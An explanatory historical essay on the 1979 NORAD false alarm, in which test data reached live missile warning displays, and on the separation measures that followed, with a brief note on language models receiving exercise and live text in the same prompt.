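# Keeping exercise and simulation data out of live missile warning systems after the 1979 NORAD false alarm

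## What did NORAD's missile warning system do, and why did it carry simulated attacks?

NORAD is the joint US-Canadian military command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. Its command post is inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. In 1979 the computers there, known as the 427M system, collected reports from satellites and radars, worked out whether missiles were on their way, and sent the result to the commanders of American nuclear forces. On 9 November of that year, the displays showed a large Soviet attack that was simulated as part of a software test.

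Officers recognized the alarm as false within minutes. The underlying problem is harder to remove, because engineers must test a warning system and officers must practise using it, and both require simulated attacks. Live data, which comes from working sensors or other current sources, then shares computers, circuits and screens with simulated data. AI systems that read and write text raise a related concern if people come to consult them in a crisis.

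### From the satellite to the command post

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, divided the system into sensors, computer centres with their communication links, and command posts. (Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater were senators, and wrote for the Senate Armed Services Committee.) The sensors came into play one after another as a missile flew:

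| Sensor | What it detected | When | Where its data went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | The heat of a burning rocket motor | Shortly after launch | All four command posts |
| Pave Paws radar | Submarine-launched missiles off the east and west coasts | Within minutes of launch | All four command posts |
| Two older radars in Florida | Submarine-launched missiles from the Gulf of Mexico | In flight | NORAD only |
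| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain | Intercontinental missiles | About halfway through a half-hour flight | NORAD only |
| Perimeter Acquisition Radar | Intercontinental missiles | Last phase of flight | NORAD only |

That was the arrangement in late 1980. A year earlier, the western Pave Paws radar was not yet in service. Engineers were still testing it in March 1980, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), a set of memoranda to the Secretary of Defense.

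The 427M consisted of 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. One of its three segments, the Space Computational Center, tracked satellites and matters little here. The other two handled warnings. A report from the radar in Greenland went first to the Communication System Segment, which managed every line into and out of Cheyenne Mountain. This segment formatted the message and routed it to the NORAD Computer System, which processed missile warning data and produced the displays in the command post.

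A device called a multiplexer then turned the main computer's output into messages for a communications line, adding the information a distant command post needed to identify and interpret them. Richard DeLauer, an under secretary of defense, read this description into the record of the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981). GAO considered the communications segment the most critical element of the system. Because everything passed through it, the segment had two computers, one working on live data and the other on standby.

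The system sent warnings to four command posts. One was NORAD's own, inside Cheyenne Mountain. Another belonged to Strategic Air Command, near Omaha, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

### Independent confirmation

The designers had satellites and radars check each other because they did not trust any single sensor. A satellite detects heat, a radar detects solid objects that reflect its beam, and few things other than a missile produce both signals in the right order. Hart and Goldwater said this cross-check, which the military calls dual phenomenology, had been a fundamental feature of the design for many years.

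A false alarm from before the satellites shows why a second kind of sensor was useful. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) recounts that on 5 October 1960 NORAD's warning system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. The radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave. Because the radar was working properly, a better one would not obviously have helped, but a second instrument that detected something other than echoes would have.

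Using both satellites and radars gives little protection against a mistake inside the computers that combine their reports. If NORAD's 427M computer system went wrong, it could display false detections from both at once, and their agreement would not confirm an attack. Catching such a mistake requires data that bypasses those computers. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars provided it by sending their data straight to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's analysis. A duty officer at Strategic Air Command could therefore compare two displays of an attack by submarine-launched missiles, one from the sensors and one computed in Cheyenne Mountain. This comparison later helped to expose the false alarm of November 1979.

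So "independent confirmation" can mean a second source that detects missiles by a different physical method or one whose data arrives by a different route, and a warning can pass one check while failing the other. Data from the early warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain went only to NORAD, so in an attack by intercontinental missiles the other three posts could see the satellite data directly but depended on Cheyenne Mountain for the radar data.

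### Three levels of conference

Officers, not computers, decided whether an attack was under way, through a series of telephone conferences that brought in more senior people at each step.

The lowest level of conference was the missile display conference. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, when a sensor reported a launch, the officer in charge at NORAD contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon's command center brought NORAD and Strategic Air Command onto one call. NORAD then told everyone whether the launch threatened North America, which it usually did not. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum for President Jimmy Carter, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown (1980) explained that duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction. A few were tracked long enough for Strategic Air Command to take precautions such as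 alerting its crews.

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, about four a day, and another 78 on possible threats to North America. In the first six months of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences, nearly twelve a day, and 69 on possible threats. The numbers were high partly because the satellites were deliberately made sensitive enough never to miss a launch, so they also reported some of the other things in the atmosphere and on the ground that give off infrared light like a missile's. NORAD also held routine conferences when it moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings.

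All the routine conferences in that count began with a sensor, either a real signal or a change of configuration. Separately, errors arose inside the computers and communications equipment. NORAD's spokesmen thought these happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of them until June 1980.

If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, the next step was a threat assessment conference. It brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it could order first steps to help forces survive an attack. Hart and Goldwater listed four of these in 1979 and 1980:

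- On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo picked up a rocket body falling out of low orbit and generated a false report of a launch.
- On 9 November 1979 simulated data entered the NORAD Computer System.
- In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine-based missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The "fan" of places where one of them might come down took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told the president's national security adviser, whose military assistant he was.
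- On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip in a communications computer produced false indications of attack.

GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. The correct count is probably four, because the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that same day, placed the incident below the level of such a conference. The rule about the NORAD commander was also looser in practice. On 9 November 1979, the deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command center called the conference, according to Brown's report to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

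The highest level was the missile attack conference, which would bring in the president. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened one for a real warning. Duty officers could get used to the lowest level by doing it several times a day, but they could only rehearse the highest, at which a president might have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Why the system carried invented attacks

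Exercise data is invented data that trainers feed to people and systems to train or rehearse them. On 6 October 1977, Carter became the first president to take part in a rehearsal of a missile attack conference, in a secret series code-named Ivory Item. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified records, has reconstructed the event. The Joint Chiefs had begun the series that May. Under their plan, the organisers would give notice and call the roll over ordinary telephone lines, then move to secure lines and call it again. An officer in the Pentagon would then talk everyone through the possible responses.

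The planners chose an attack by intercontinental missiles for Carter's exercise because it left time for discussion, with about 17 minutes of warning compared with little more than five for missiles from submarines. Among other complaints afterwards, Carter asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. His deputy national security adviser remembered more than twenty people on the call, most of them strangers to the president. The White House then cut the number of participants, and the planners began to simplify the handbook of nuclear options. Carter's decision in the exercise remains unknown.

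Earlier sessions had exposed more basic faults. One session failed because the Secretary of Defense could not get all the chiefs and commanders onto a single secure call. In another, the duty officer did not call the White House switchboard at the start, and by the time anyone asked for the national security adviser it was too late. A rehearsal using separate telephones and stand-ins probably would not have found either problem.

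The declassified records of the 1977 rehearsal describe a scripted telephone call, and none of them shows simulated missile data running through the 427M, which came on line only in 1979. But the military wanted exercises to move closer to the real equipment. In 1978 General David Jones, by then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that NORAD's Canadian officers should be allowed to take part so that the exercise could use the displays and systems of a real crisis. A version planned in August 1979 was to be held without notice and train officers to use data from the warning systems.

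Test data is also invented, but its purpose is to check software or equipment, and it may not involve a trainee. The 427M needed a lot of checking. It was conceived in 1968 and in use by 1979, but GAO did not expect it to reach its formal initial operating capability until November 1981. Its standard military computers were poorly suited to real-time work, so programmers had to write more complicated software around them, and they had put off 49 warning requirements for lack of computer capacity. Software in that condition keeps changing, and someone has to test each change, including under the load of a simulated mass attack.

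Before 1980 NORAD ran its tests on the live system, although it had seen the danger. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's briefers told Hart in December 1979 that the command had recommended an isolated auxiliary computer for testing but had been turned down for lack of funds.

Even with a separate test computer, NORAD would still have had reason to put some test data on working equipment, because only a message that travels the whole warning chain can show that the chain works. The Joint Chiefs described a March 1980 test in which simulated data ran between a satellite ground station, NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, and the organisers notified all users 72 hours ahead. Software that treats test messages differently from real ones has not been fully tested, but if it treats them the same way, it will display the test as an attack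 unless something else stops it.

NORAD continuously sent line-check messages over the circuits that would carry a real warning, so that other command posts could confirm that their connections worked. These messages were not meant to simulate an attack, but until the summer of 1980 they had the same format as an attack message, with zeros for the number of missiles. A fault that changed a zero could therefore turn a routine check into a warning, as happened in June 1980.

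### Language models

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers written requests in words. The training text can include news reports, histories, manuals, novels and accounts of wargames. Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as military documents. Both kinds of training change the model itself. The prompt is the text the model receives with a particular request, such as instructions, a question and any relevant reports, and it leaves the model unchanged. Part of the prompt may come from a document store, a searchable collection from which the surrounding software copies passages that seem relevant. A language-model adviser would summarise, assess or make recommendations for people handling a crisis. Public sources do not establish that any national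 warning system uses one. If one did, a current radar report and a page from an old exercise script could both arrive as text in the same prompt.

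## How did a simulated Soviet attack reach the live screens on 9 November 1979?

NORAD was still testing unfinished software on its 427M computer system, so a simulated attack could appear on the same displays as a real warning. This happened on the morning of 9 November, and for a few minutes officers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon had to work out whether the Soviet Union had started a nuclear war.

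Many claims about that morning are wrong, or at least doubtful. The best single source is a top-secret memorandum that Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, wrote for President Carter within two weeks, and that Odom passed up through the White House. Brown could question everyone involved, and Carter could demand the facts. But Brown also had a department to defend, and he ended with a list of points to stress if Congress, the press or the allies asked questions.

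### The first eight minutes

The displays showed an all-out attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, lists the apparent targets as command centres, nuclear-armed bombers and land-based missiles. He writes that operators had seen false warnings before, but that this pattern was unmistakable. According to a 2020 posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 ballistic missiles. Brown mentioned more than 200 launched from submarines, so the others were presumably land-based.

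The 427M forwarded warnings automatically, and according to Brown, that morning it sent them to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The National Security Archive reports that the attack appeared simultaneously at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre. Officers at different command posts could not have confirmed the attack by comparing their screens, because every copy came from the same computers.

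NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. They began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid, which Brown considered the proper response. Meanwhile the Pentagon's command center opened the threat assessment conference.

In less than a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon found details in the warning that did not fit a real mass attack, helped by data sent to them directly from the sensors. People at NORAD noticed inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites showed no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, while NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on their way.

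Brown reported that the satellites, their transmission systems and the radars were all operating normally, so the lack of detections was evidence that no attack was under way. The scenario also included submarines, which probably made the false alarm easier to recognize. If the display had shown only newly launched intercontinental missiles, the lack of detections by the early warning radars would have meant little for the first quarter of an hour, and only the satellite data could have shown during that time that NORAD's computers were wrong.

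According to the Archive, NORAD alerted its interceptor force and ten fighters launched at once, though Marshall Shulman (1979), a State Department adviser on Soviet policy, wrote of "a dozen planes". Interceptors are built to shoot down bombers and could not have stopped the missiles shown on the display. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, without the president or the Secretary of Defense on board.

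Brown gave no takeoff times, so his memo does not show whether the pilots took off before or after officers began to doubt the warning. He told Carter that the rules for launching both kinds of aircraft needed review. The State Department then told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), his book on accidents in the American nuclear forces, that there had been no earlier alert.

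The alarm's duration depends on the start and end points used. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, test data flowed into the operational side of the system for three minutes, and eight minutes passed between the data's first appearance and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. Brown gave a shorter time for the conference to reach its conclusion.

| What the figure measures | Duration | Source |
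|---|---|---|
| First alert to the first anomalies noticed at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon | Under 1 minute | Brown |
| Test data entering the live side of the system | 3 minutes | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| First alarm to the finding that the threat was false | Under 6 minutes | Brown |
| Appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment | 8 minutes | Air Force Historical Foundation |

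These figures need not conflict. The test data could have stopped after three minutes while officers went on checking, and the people on the conference call could have agreed that the threat was false a couple of minutes before NORAD gave its formal assessment. That is a guess. The Foundation's note is also a very brief one, and it dates the film *WarGames* to 1980, three years too early. But the Archive's 2020 posting gives eight minutes as well. (Its heading has NORAD concluding that an "Attack Was Underway", where the sense requires "no attack".)

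The conference took six minutes to reach its verdict, which Brown presented as good news. But the planning figure for Carter's 1977 exercise allowed little more than five minutes' warning of a submarine attack, so if the 200 missiles had been real, the first might have landed before the verdict. The doubts in the first minute therefore mattered more than the verdict, and Brown gave them as part of the reason nobody convened a missile attack conference and brought in the president.

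### The story of the wrong tape

The usual explanation, that somebody loaded the wrong tape, came from the Pentagon. Officials briefed reporters in the days after the alarm, and according to the National Security Archive, newspapers then reported that a NORAD staff member had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, repeated the exercise tape story in his 1996 memoirs. On the fortieth anniversary, UPI (2019) described a missile launch drill that set off a real alarm.

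Brown described the inadvertent introduction of a test attack scenario into NORAD's warning display, and did not mention a tape or a drill. He told Carter that in future nobody would connect "the test computer" to the main system without coordinating it and warning everyone concerned. GAO auditors also wrote that test data had entered the operational system inadvertently, and Hart and Goldwater referred to simulated data. On this evidence, the data existed to check software and was not being used to train a crew. Even people inside the government confused software testing with crew training. A week after the alarm, Shulman drafted a reply to Moscow that referred to a malfunction during a military training exercise.

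A tape may still have been involved. On 28 November, the State Department told NATO representatives that part of a test tape had been transmitted by mistake and that no operator had made an error. The Archive considers that explanation reasonably accurate, so the popular story may be wrong that a technician chose the wrong tape. More care or better labels could keep a technician from picking up a training tape instead of the proper one, but they would not have prevented the false alarm if the tape was the right one for the test and its contents reached the live display through a path between the two.

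Nobody showed exactly how the simulated attack reached the live screens. In March 1980 Lieutenant General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, summarized the investigation for the Air Force Chief of Staff and traced the failure to the Message Generator Recorder. Judging by its name, this equipment probably created and stored test messages. A formal test and earlier trials had failed to reproduce what it did on 9 November. Hartinger could not say whether the cause was "human error computer error or a combination of both".

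Several kinds of fault would leave investigators in that position. A component might fail intermittently, or two programs might interfere only when their timing coincided. Someone might also have thrown a switch or made a connection and not remembered it, or not admitted it. These are only possibilities. Less than three weeks after the event, the State Department stated firmly that there was no operator error. NORAD's commander was not willing to go that far even after four months.

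Brown also told Carter that the new rule on connecting the test computer had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Such a rule can work even if nobody understands the original fault, because data cannot cross without a connection. But it works only if the data did cross by that connection and people obey the rule.

Odom wrote in his covering note that Brown's memo added very little to what Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, had told President Carter the week before. Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, wrote on Odom's note that the memo was "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball" from which nobody could work out what had happened. He wanted Brown to supply an explicit account. Aaron's comment is printed in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a volume of the State Department's published records.

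### The test computer NORAD did not get

Senator Hart went to Colorado after the alarm and asked why NORAD had allowed development testing on the 427M at all. Lieutenant General Bruce Brown and the other briefers answered that the command had asked for an isolated test computer but had not received the money. They reported the conversation to the Pentagon in a message dated 20 December 1979, which the National Security Archive later published.

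There are good reasons to believe this account, even though it comes from NORAD and shifted the blame from NORAD to whoever controlled the budget. The briefers repeated it in a secret message to the Joint Chiefs and the assistant secretary of defense responsible for command and communications, who were well placed to object if it was untrue. The following year, the Pentagon also paid for a separate test centre, the Off-Site Test Facility.

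Brown's memo shows that a test computer of some kind already existed in November 1979, but NORAD had none that it could keep separate from the working system. The Archive describes the 427M as overworked, and on machines that busy, testing put live work at risk and also competed with it for computer time. The briefers avoided discussing with Hart how the 427M was tied to the Pentagon's worldwide programme of standard military computers. The Archive suggests that they were wary because GAO and others doubted whether those computers could meet NORAD's needs.

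### Why nothing stopped the data

Sharing equipment made the accident possible, but people still had to miss that the data came from a test. The display apparently carried no sign that this was a test. Brown did not say so, but he wrote that the operations staff could not immediately identify the attack as spurious, and a visible label would have let them do so at a glance. Everyone had to judge the warning by its content, which was designed to resemble a Soviet attack.

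The November false alarm was harder to recognize than the one in June 1980, when a faulty chip generated false warnings. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers had three reasons to doubt the warning on 3 June: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. In November the attack was coherent, and Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw the same information as NORAD. The only one of these clues left was that the sensors had detected nothing. Realistic test data in a live warning system is worse than random errors because it lacks the inconsistencies that would show it to be false.

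The system then forwarded the warning automatically, without approval from an officer in Cheyenne Mountain, so NORAD had no chance to catch the data first. Brown defended this with some reason, since waiting for approval would lose time that commanders would badly need in a real attack. But it also meant that a local mistake reached several headquarters at once, and officers there began to act on it while NORAD was still finding out what it was. NORAD's command post could not see the messages it was sending to the other headquarters. Hart and Goldwater found that engineers added a display of these messages only after June 1980.

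Data that bypassed NORAD's computers stopped the alarm. Brown concluded from this that the system had worked as designed. He called the event a "freak incident" and praised the judgment of the people involved. Brzezinski reported this to Carter as a vindication of the system.

Sagan disagreed. In *The Limits of Safety* he treated the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as accidents that complex systems produce in normal operation, and as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. He thought officials who blamed a cheap chip or a man with the wrong tape were avoiding that lesson. He also argued that the outcome depended partly on circumstances. If the alarm had come during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and launched bombers, or worse.

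A coincidence with a real launch was unlikely, but not extremely so. NORAD and the other posts held about 1,600 missile display conferences in 1979. At that rate, the chance of one beginning in any given three minutes was slightly under 1%. Many of those conferences had nothing to do with a Soviet launch, and one or two real launches would not have looked much like 1,400 missiles on a screen. A coincidence with a crisis is a more serious worry, because a crisis could last for weeks and would affect how people interpreted every warning during it.

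The evidence favours Sagan's account of what caused the accident. NORAD had already identified the hazard and asked for the remedy, so the accident should not be called a "freak". Brown's account of how officers contained the alarm is harder to fault, at least for a quiet morning when every sensor was working.

### Did nuclear forces go on alert?

Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear forces. Many later accounts contradict him. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Such claims date back to at least 1981, when the Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reported that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missile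 silos were on alert.

Brown is probably right about the orders. Strategic Air Command would have had records of any change in alert status, so he had little to gain by telling the president something those records could disprove. He did have a motive to play the incident down, since his first point for Congress, the press and the allies was that the strategic nuclear forces had never been activated. But the National Security Archive, which is not inclined to defend the Pentagon, lists only the fighters and the airborne command post in its description of the defensive actions on 9 November. Its introduction does mention alert actions by bomber and missile forces, but in a sentence that covers the alarms of both 1979 and 1980.

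Grouping the alarms together may explain part of the confusion. Bomber crews did go to their aircraft and start the engines in June 1980, and a writer summarising all the alarms at once could easily attach this to the more famous November 1979 alarm. The conflicting accounts of the missile crews are harder to explain. Brown's memo does not rule out that launch crews received word of an attack without any order to raise their alert level, in which case both Brown and the *Crimson* would be correct.

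### The call at three in the morning

Officials told the *New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to justify notifying top government or military leaders. Carter wrote on Brown's memo that this "was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian.

On 14 November, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He added that, according to press accounts, neither the president nor his Secretary of Defense had heard about it at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, but Shulman thought Americans would have worried just as much about a similar alarm on the Soviet side.

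Gates's memoirs recount the best-known story about 9 November as Brzezinski told it to him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before calling the president, and told Odom to make sure that Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called back to say that there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had reported no launches.

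The passage contains no date. The Archive assigned it to 9 November in its 2012 posting, as have many others. Kimball dated the call to 3 June 1980, but an almost identical text published at about the same time, Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), dated it to 9 November. 3 October 1979 is also possible, because Odom certainly took a call early that morning.

| | 3 October 1979 | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 |
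|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the alarm | 4 a.m. | Morning, not the middle of the night | 2.26 a.m. |
| Missiles reported | One | 1,400 | Two, then changing numbers |
| Bombers | No report of an alert | No alert, by Brown's account | Crews started their engines |
| Cause | A falling rocket body | Test data | A faulty chip |

October is the easiest date to exclude. Odom's memo to Brzezinski that same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), describes how the Pentagon put Odom on a conference call at four in the morning. A West Coast radar had indicated with high confidence that one submarine-launched missile would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. He added that, by the rules, the duty officer should have called a higher conference that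 included Brzezinski and Brown. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom would hardly have needed to explain all this to Brzezinski if he had woken him three times that night. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) also treats the call as Odom's own experience.

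The time of day is evidence against linking the story of Brzezinski being woken to 9 November. That false alarm came after the working day had begun, so nobody needed to wake him. Writers who accept the story have had to move the alarm into the night, as UPI did. The detail about the bombers is also hard to reconcile with Brown's statement that nobody activated them.

June fits better because that month's alarm began at 2.26 a.m. in Washington, bomber crews did start their engines, and the sensors again contradicted the computers. The figure of 2,200 may also point to June, since the faulty chip was replacing zeros with twos, though this could not have produced 250. The Archive's 2020 posting quotes Odom on the conference of 3 June: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

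The June date has problems too. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to November. Odom's remark reads like news, which would be odd if he was writing to Brzezinski after telephoning him repeatedly during the night. *Missile Warning Incident*, Brzezinski's memo to Carter the day after the June alarm, does not mention a call to Brzezinski. He might have left it out because he had told the president in person, or because the memo was answering two specific questions about the computers. The omission is still surprising if he had come within a minute of waking the president to recommend a nuclear response.

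The call most likely came on 3 June 1980, and Brzezinski or Gates, looking back over several alarms, mistakenly gave it the cause of the November one. The story is second-hand and appeared in print some sixteen years after the events, so its numbers may also have changed in the retelling. If the call did come in June, a defective chip caused the alarm that reportedly brought the White House closest to retaliation. The test data of 9 November caused ten fighters and the president's command aircraft to take off, but there would then be no good evidence that it brought anyone within a minute of advising Carter to strike back.

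## What did NORAD change to keep testing away from the live system?

After 9 November 1979 NORAD still had unfinished software to test, and the only complete system it could test on was the live one. The 427M had only just caught up with the computers it replaced. It reached what the Air Force called "equivalent operational capability" in September 1979, two months before the alarm, according to Conoley (1990), in *Cheyenne Mountain System Acquisitions*. (Ellis Conoley was an Air Force officer who had worked with the mountain's computers since 1972 and had a junior place on the team that investigated the false alarms.)

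NORAD first restricted connections to the test computer. It then built a second set of computers outside Cheyenne Mountain. After more false alarms in June 1980, it also had the first set's equipment, wiring and software checked.

### The connection rule

Under the rule that Brown described to Carter, in the memo that Odom passed on, engineers could still connect the test computer to the main system if they coordinated it in advance and warned everyone concerned.

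Coordination gives someone the chance to postpone a test, for instance if a sensor is out of service that day. Warning officers about the test helps if test data leaks anyway, because they already know a test is running when they see an attack on their screens. But an officer who expects simulated missiles may dismiss real ones that appear during the test, so someone has to keep watching the data straight from the sensors.

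A Test Control office opened in 1980 to carry out this rule, according to *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an undated article by Smith, an Air Force public affairs writer. When Smith wrote, the office had 18 members, and at least six worked on each test or exercise. They reconfigured the working systems for air defence, space surveillance and missile warning so that radars and operations centres could safely take part, but they did not test software or hardware themselves. They also kept all the participants on one voice call so that everyone knew what the others were doing.

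The office handled about 150 of these configurations a year, a few of them for national exercises involving the Joint Chiefs of Staff. So the military kept putting simulated data on working equipment, and it still relied on notice and supervision for those tests and exercises.

### The Off-Site Test Facility

NORAD's Off-Site Test Facility let engineers develop and test changes to the 427M's software and hardware away from the live system. It was a complete computer centre in Colorado Springs, electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, and it worked in the same way as the 427M. NORAD leased the computers from Honeywell and bought some other equipment from Ford Aerospace. Hart and Goldwater reported that the facility began operating on 29 September 1980 and was due to be fully operational in March 1981.

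GAO put the cost of the facility at $16 million. *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (Bowsher, 1985), by Comptroller General Charles Bowsher, the head of GAO, gave a combined cost of "over $16 million" for the facility, better test procedures and the repair of the faulty chip of June 1980. The chip cost 46 cents, so the two figures probably cover nearly the same expenses.

The Pentagon approved the test facility unusually fast. Approving the requirement for a military computer normally took six to nine months, and getting permission to buy it from the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, took another six to nine. The test facility got through both stages in less than two months. Upgrades to warning systems typically took five to seven years from concept to operation, but this one took less than a year. When NORAD was refused money for a test computer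 before the alarm, the reason was evidently that the project had low priority, not that it was too hard to build.

GAO also considered the $16 million facility necessary for finishing the 427M, which would have been a reason to build it even without the November alarm. The spending therefore does not by itself show that others in the Pentagon lacked Brown's confidence in the connection rule.

The Air Force had already used an experimental test facility in the 1960s while it built the 427M's predecessor. Conoley found that a 1966 review recommended test systems and a mock-up command post for similar programmes in future. The reviewers wanted these close to the users but under the developers' control, because they feared that the users would take over the test equipment for real operations. The planners of the 427M then cut the number of large mission computers from eleven to two, partly to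 save money, and had to add a third later. That left little spare capacity for testing.

Engineers can stress-test a replica by sending it more and more messages until it slows down or fails. Doing this on the live 427M would have put the country's missile warning at risk. At the Off-Site Test Facility, they could crash the system, restart it, and rerun the same simulated attack to look for the fault. The attack could be as realistic as they wanted because it had no path to the live displays.

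Engineers still needed the real radars and lines to test the whole warning chain, because the replica reproduced only the computers. The Test Control office therefore still had work to do.

Keeping two systems identical also takes constant effort. The other three command posts processed missile warnings on their own computers, which handled data slightly differently from NORAD's. They could have produced a different assessment of an attack from the same reports. The Air Force recognized the problem in 1980, and five years later Bowsher told Congress that about half the differences remained.

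Those computers used different hardware and software from the 427M, so a replica should have been easier to keep up to date. But NORAD's support staff also struggled to keep a system they were writing themselves up to date. In the late 1980s, one team was developing Granite Sentry, which was to replace part of the 427M, while other programmers kept changing the 427M. Conoley, who led the team, reports that those changes forced it to rewrite about 15,000 lines of code. The rewriting used up much of the time the team had gained through months of overtime, even though managers had agreed to release only one new version of the 427M a year except in emergencies. Each change to the live system creates similar work for a test facility, and if nobody does that work, software can pass its tests in Colorado Springs and still fail in Cheyenne Mountain.

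### Checking what was installed

Keeping test and live equipment apart requires knowing what is connected to what. Engineers call this configuration control: rules that fix what is installed and connected, who may change it, and how they check each change. In 1980 NORAD brought in outside organisations to check the 427M, and Hart and Goldwater listed their work:

- Honeywell audited all of its equipment in the 427M to verify that it was configured correctly.
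- The Air Force Communications Command checked more than 400 circuits containing over 3,000 wires. It corrected errors both in the wiring and in the documents that described it.
- Teledyne Brown Engineering, a contractor, began an audit of how the parts of the software fitted together.

The second check found that the system's records were partly wrong. Someone could have followed the connection rule carefully, consulted the wiring documents, and still been mistaken about where a signal would go. Hart and Goldwater did not report that any of the errors had connected test equipment to a live line.

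Teledyne Brown's early findings were favourable. Its auditors could trace requirements through to test plans and reports, and new versions of the software were small enough to manage. Programmers made few "octal patches" and controlled them tightly. These are changes written as numbers directly into the machine code, without changing the source code. Programmers use them for quick repairs, but if they do not record them, the running software no longer matches the software on file, and a copy made for a test facility will be wrong.

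The auditors also thought the test control and safety procedures looked excellent. Bowsher later blamed the false alarms partly on "lax test procedures". Both judgements could be right, since the auditors saw the procedures nearly a year after the November alarm.

These audits were part of the response to the June 1980 alarms, which involved a failed chip and no test scenario. Later accounts often present all the reforms as a response to the 1979 simulated attack.

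| Change | Date | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD takes over all remaining 427M contracts | September 1979 | Earlier delays and criticism |
| Connection rule | November 1979 | The November 1979 alarm |
| Test Control office | 1980 | The November 1979 alarm |
| Off-Site Test Facility opens | 29 September 1980 | The November 1979 alarm |
| Equipment and wiring audits completed | By October 1980 | The June 1980 alarms |
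| 427M returns to normal operation | 6 November 1980 | The June 1980 alarms |
| System Integration Office opens | 1 January 1981 | The June 1980 alarms |

After June 1980 NORAD also added checks on its outgoing messages. NORAD switched to a backup computer on 6 June, and Brown approved the 427M's return to normal operation five months later, after a team of industry experts unanimously agreed that the corrections were adequate.

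Management was also a weakness. In 1975, eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices were working on the 427M, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. GAO praised the decision to put all of NORAD's computer purchasing under its commander. But NORAD had already taken over the contracts before the November alarm, so the change could not have been a response to the alarm, and it did not prevent it.

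No single commander controlled the whole warning system. Strategic Air Command managed the sensors, another Air Force command ran the communications, and a third developed new equipment. Hart and Goldwater found no evidence that this division had contributed to the June alarms, but they recommended that a single commander manage these resources. The System Integration Office was a more modest step. Richard DeLauer told the House Committee on Government Operations that it would be responsible for the technical soundness of the entire warning system.

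### Did the remedy work?

In May 1981 GAO concluded that, because NORAD no longer tested on the live 427M, "this type of false alert should not recur". But The Christian Science Monitor's *Home-front shield needs replacing, Congress told* reported that GAO's acting head, Milton Socolar, told a House subcommittee that same month that the NORAD situation was "very close to critical". Hartinger pointed in response to the improvements made since the false alarms.

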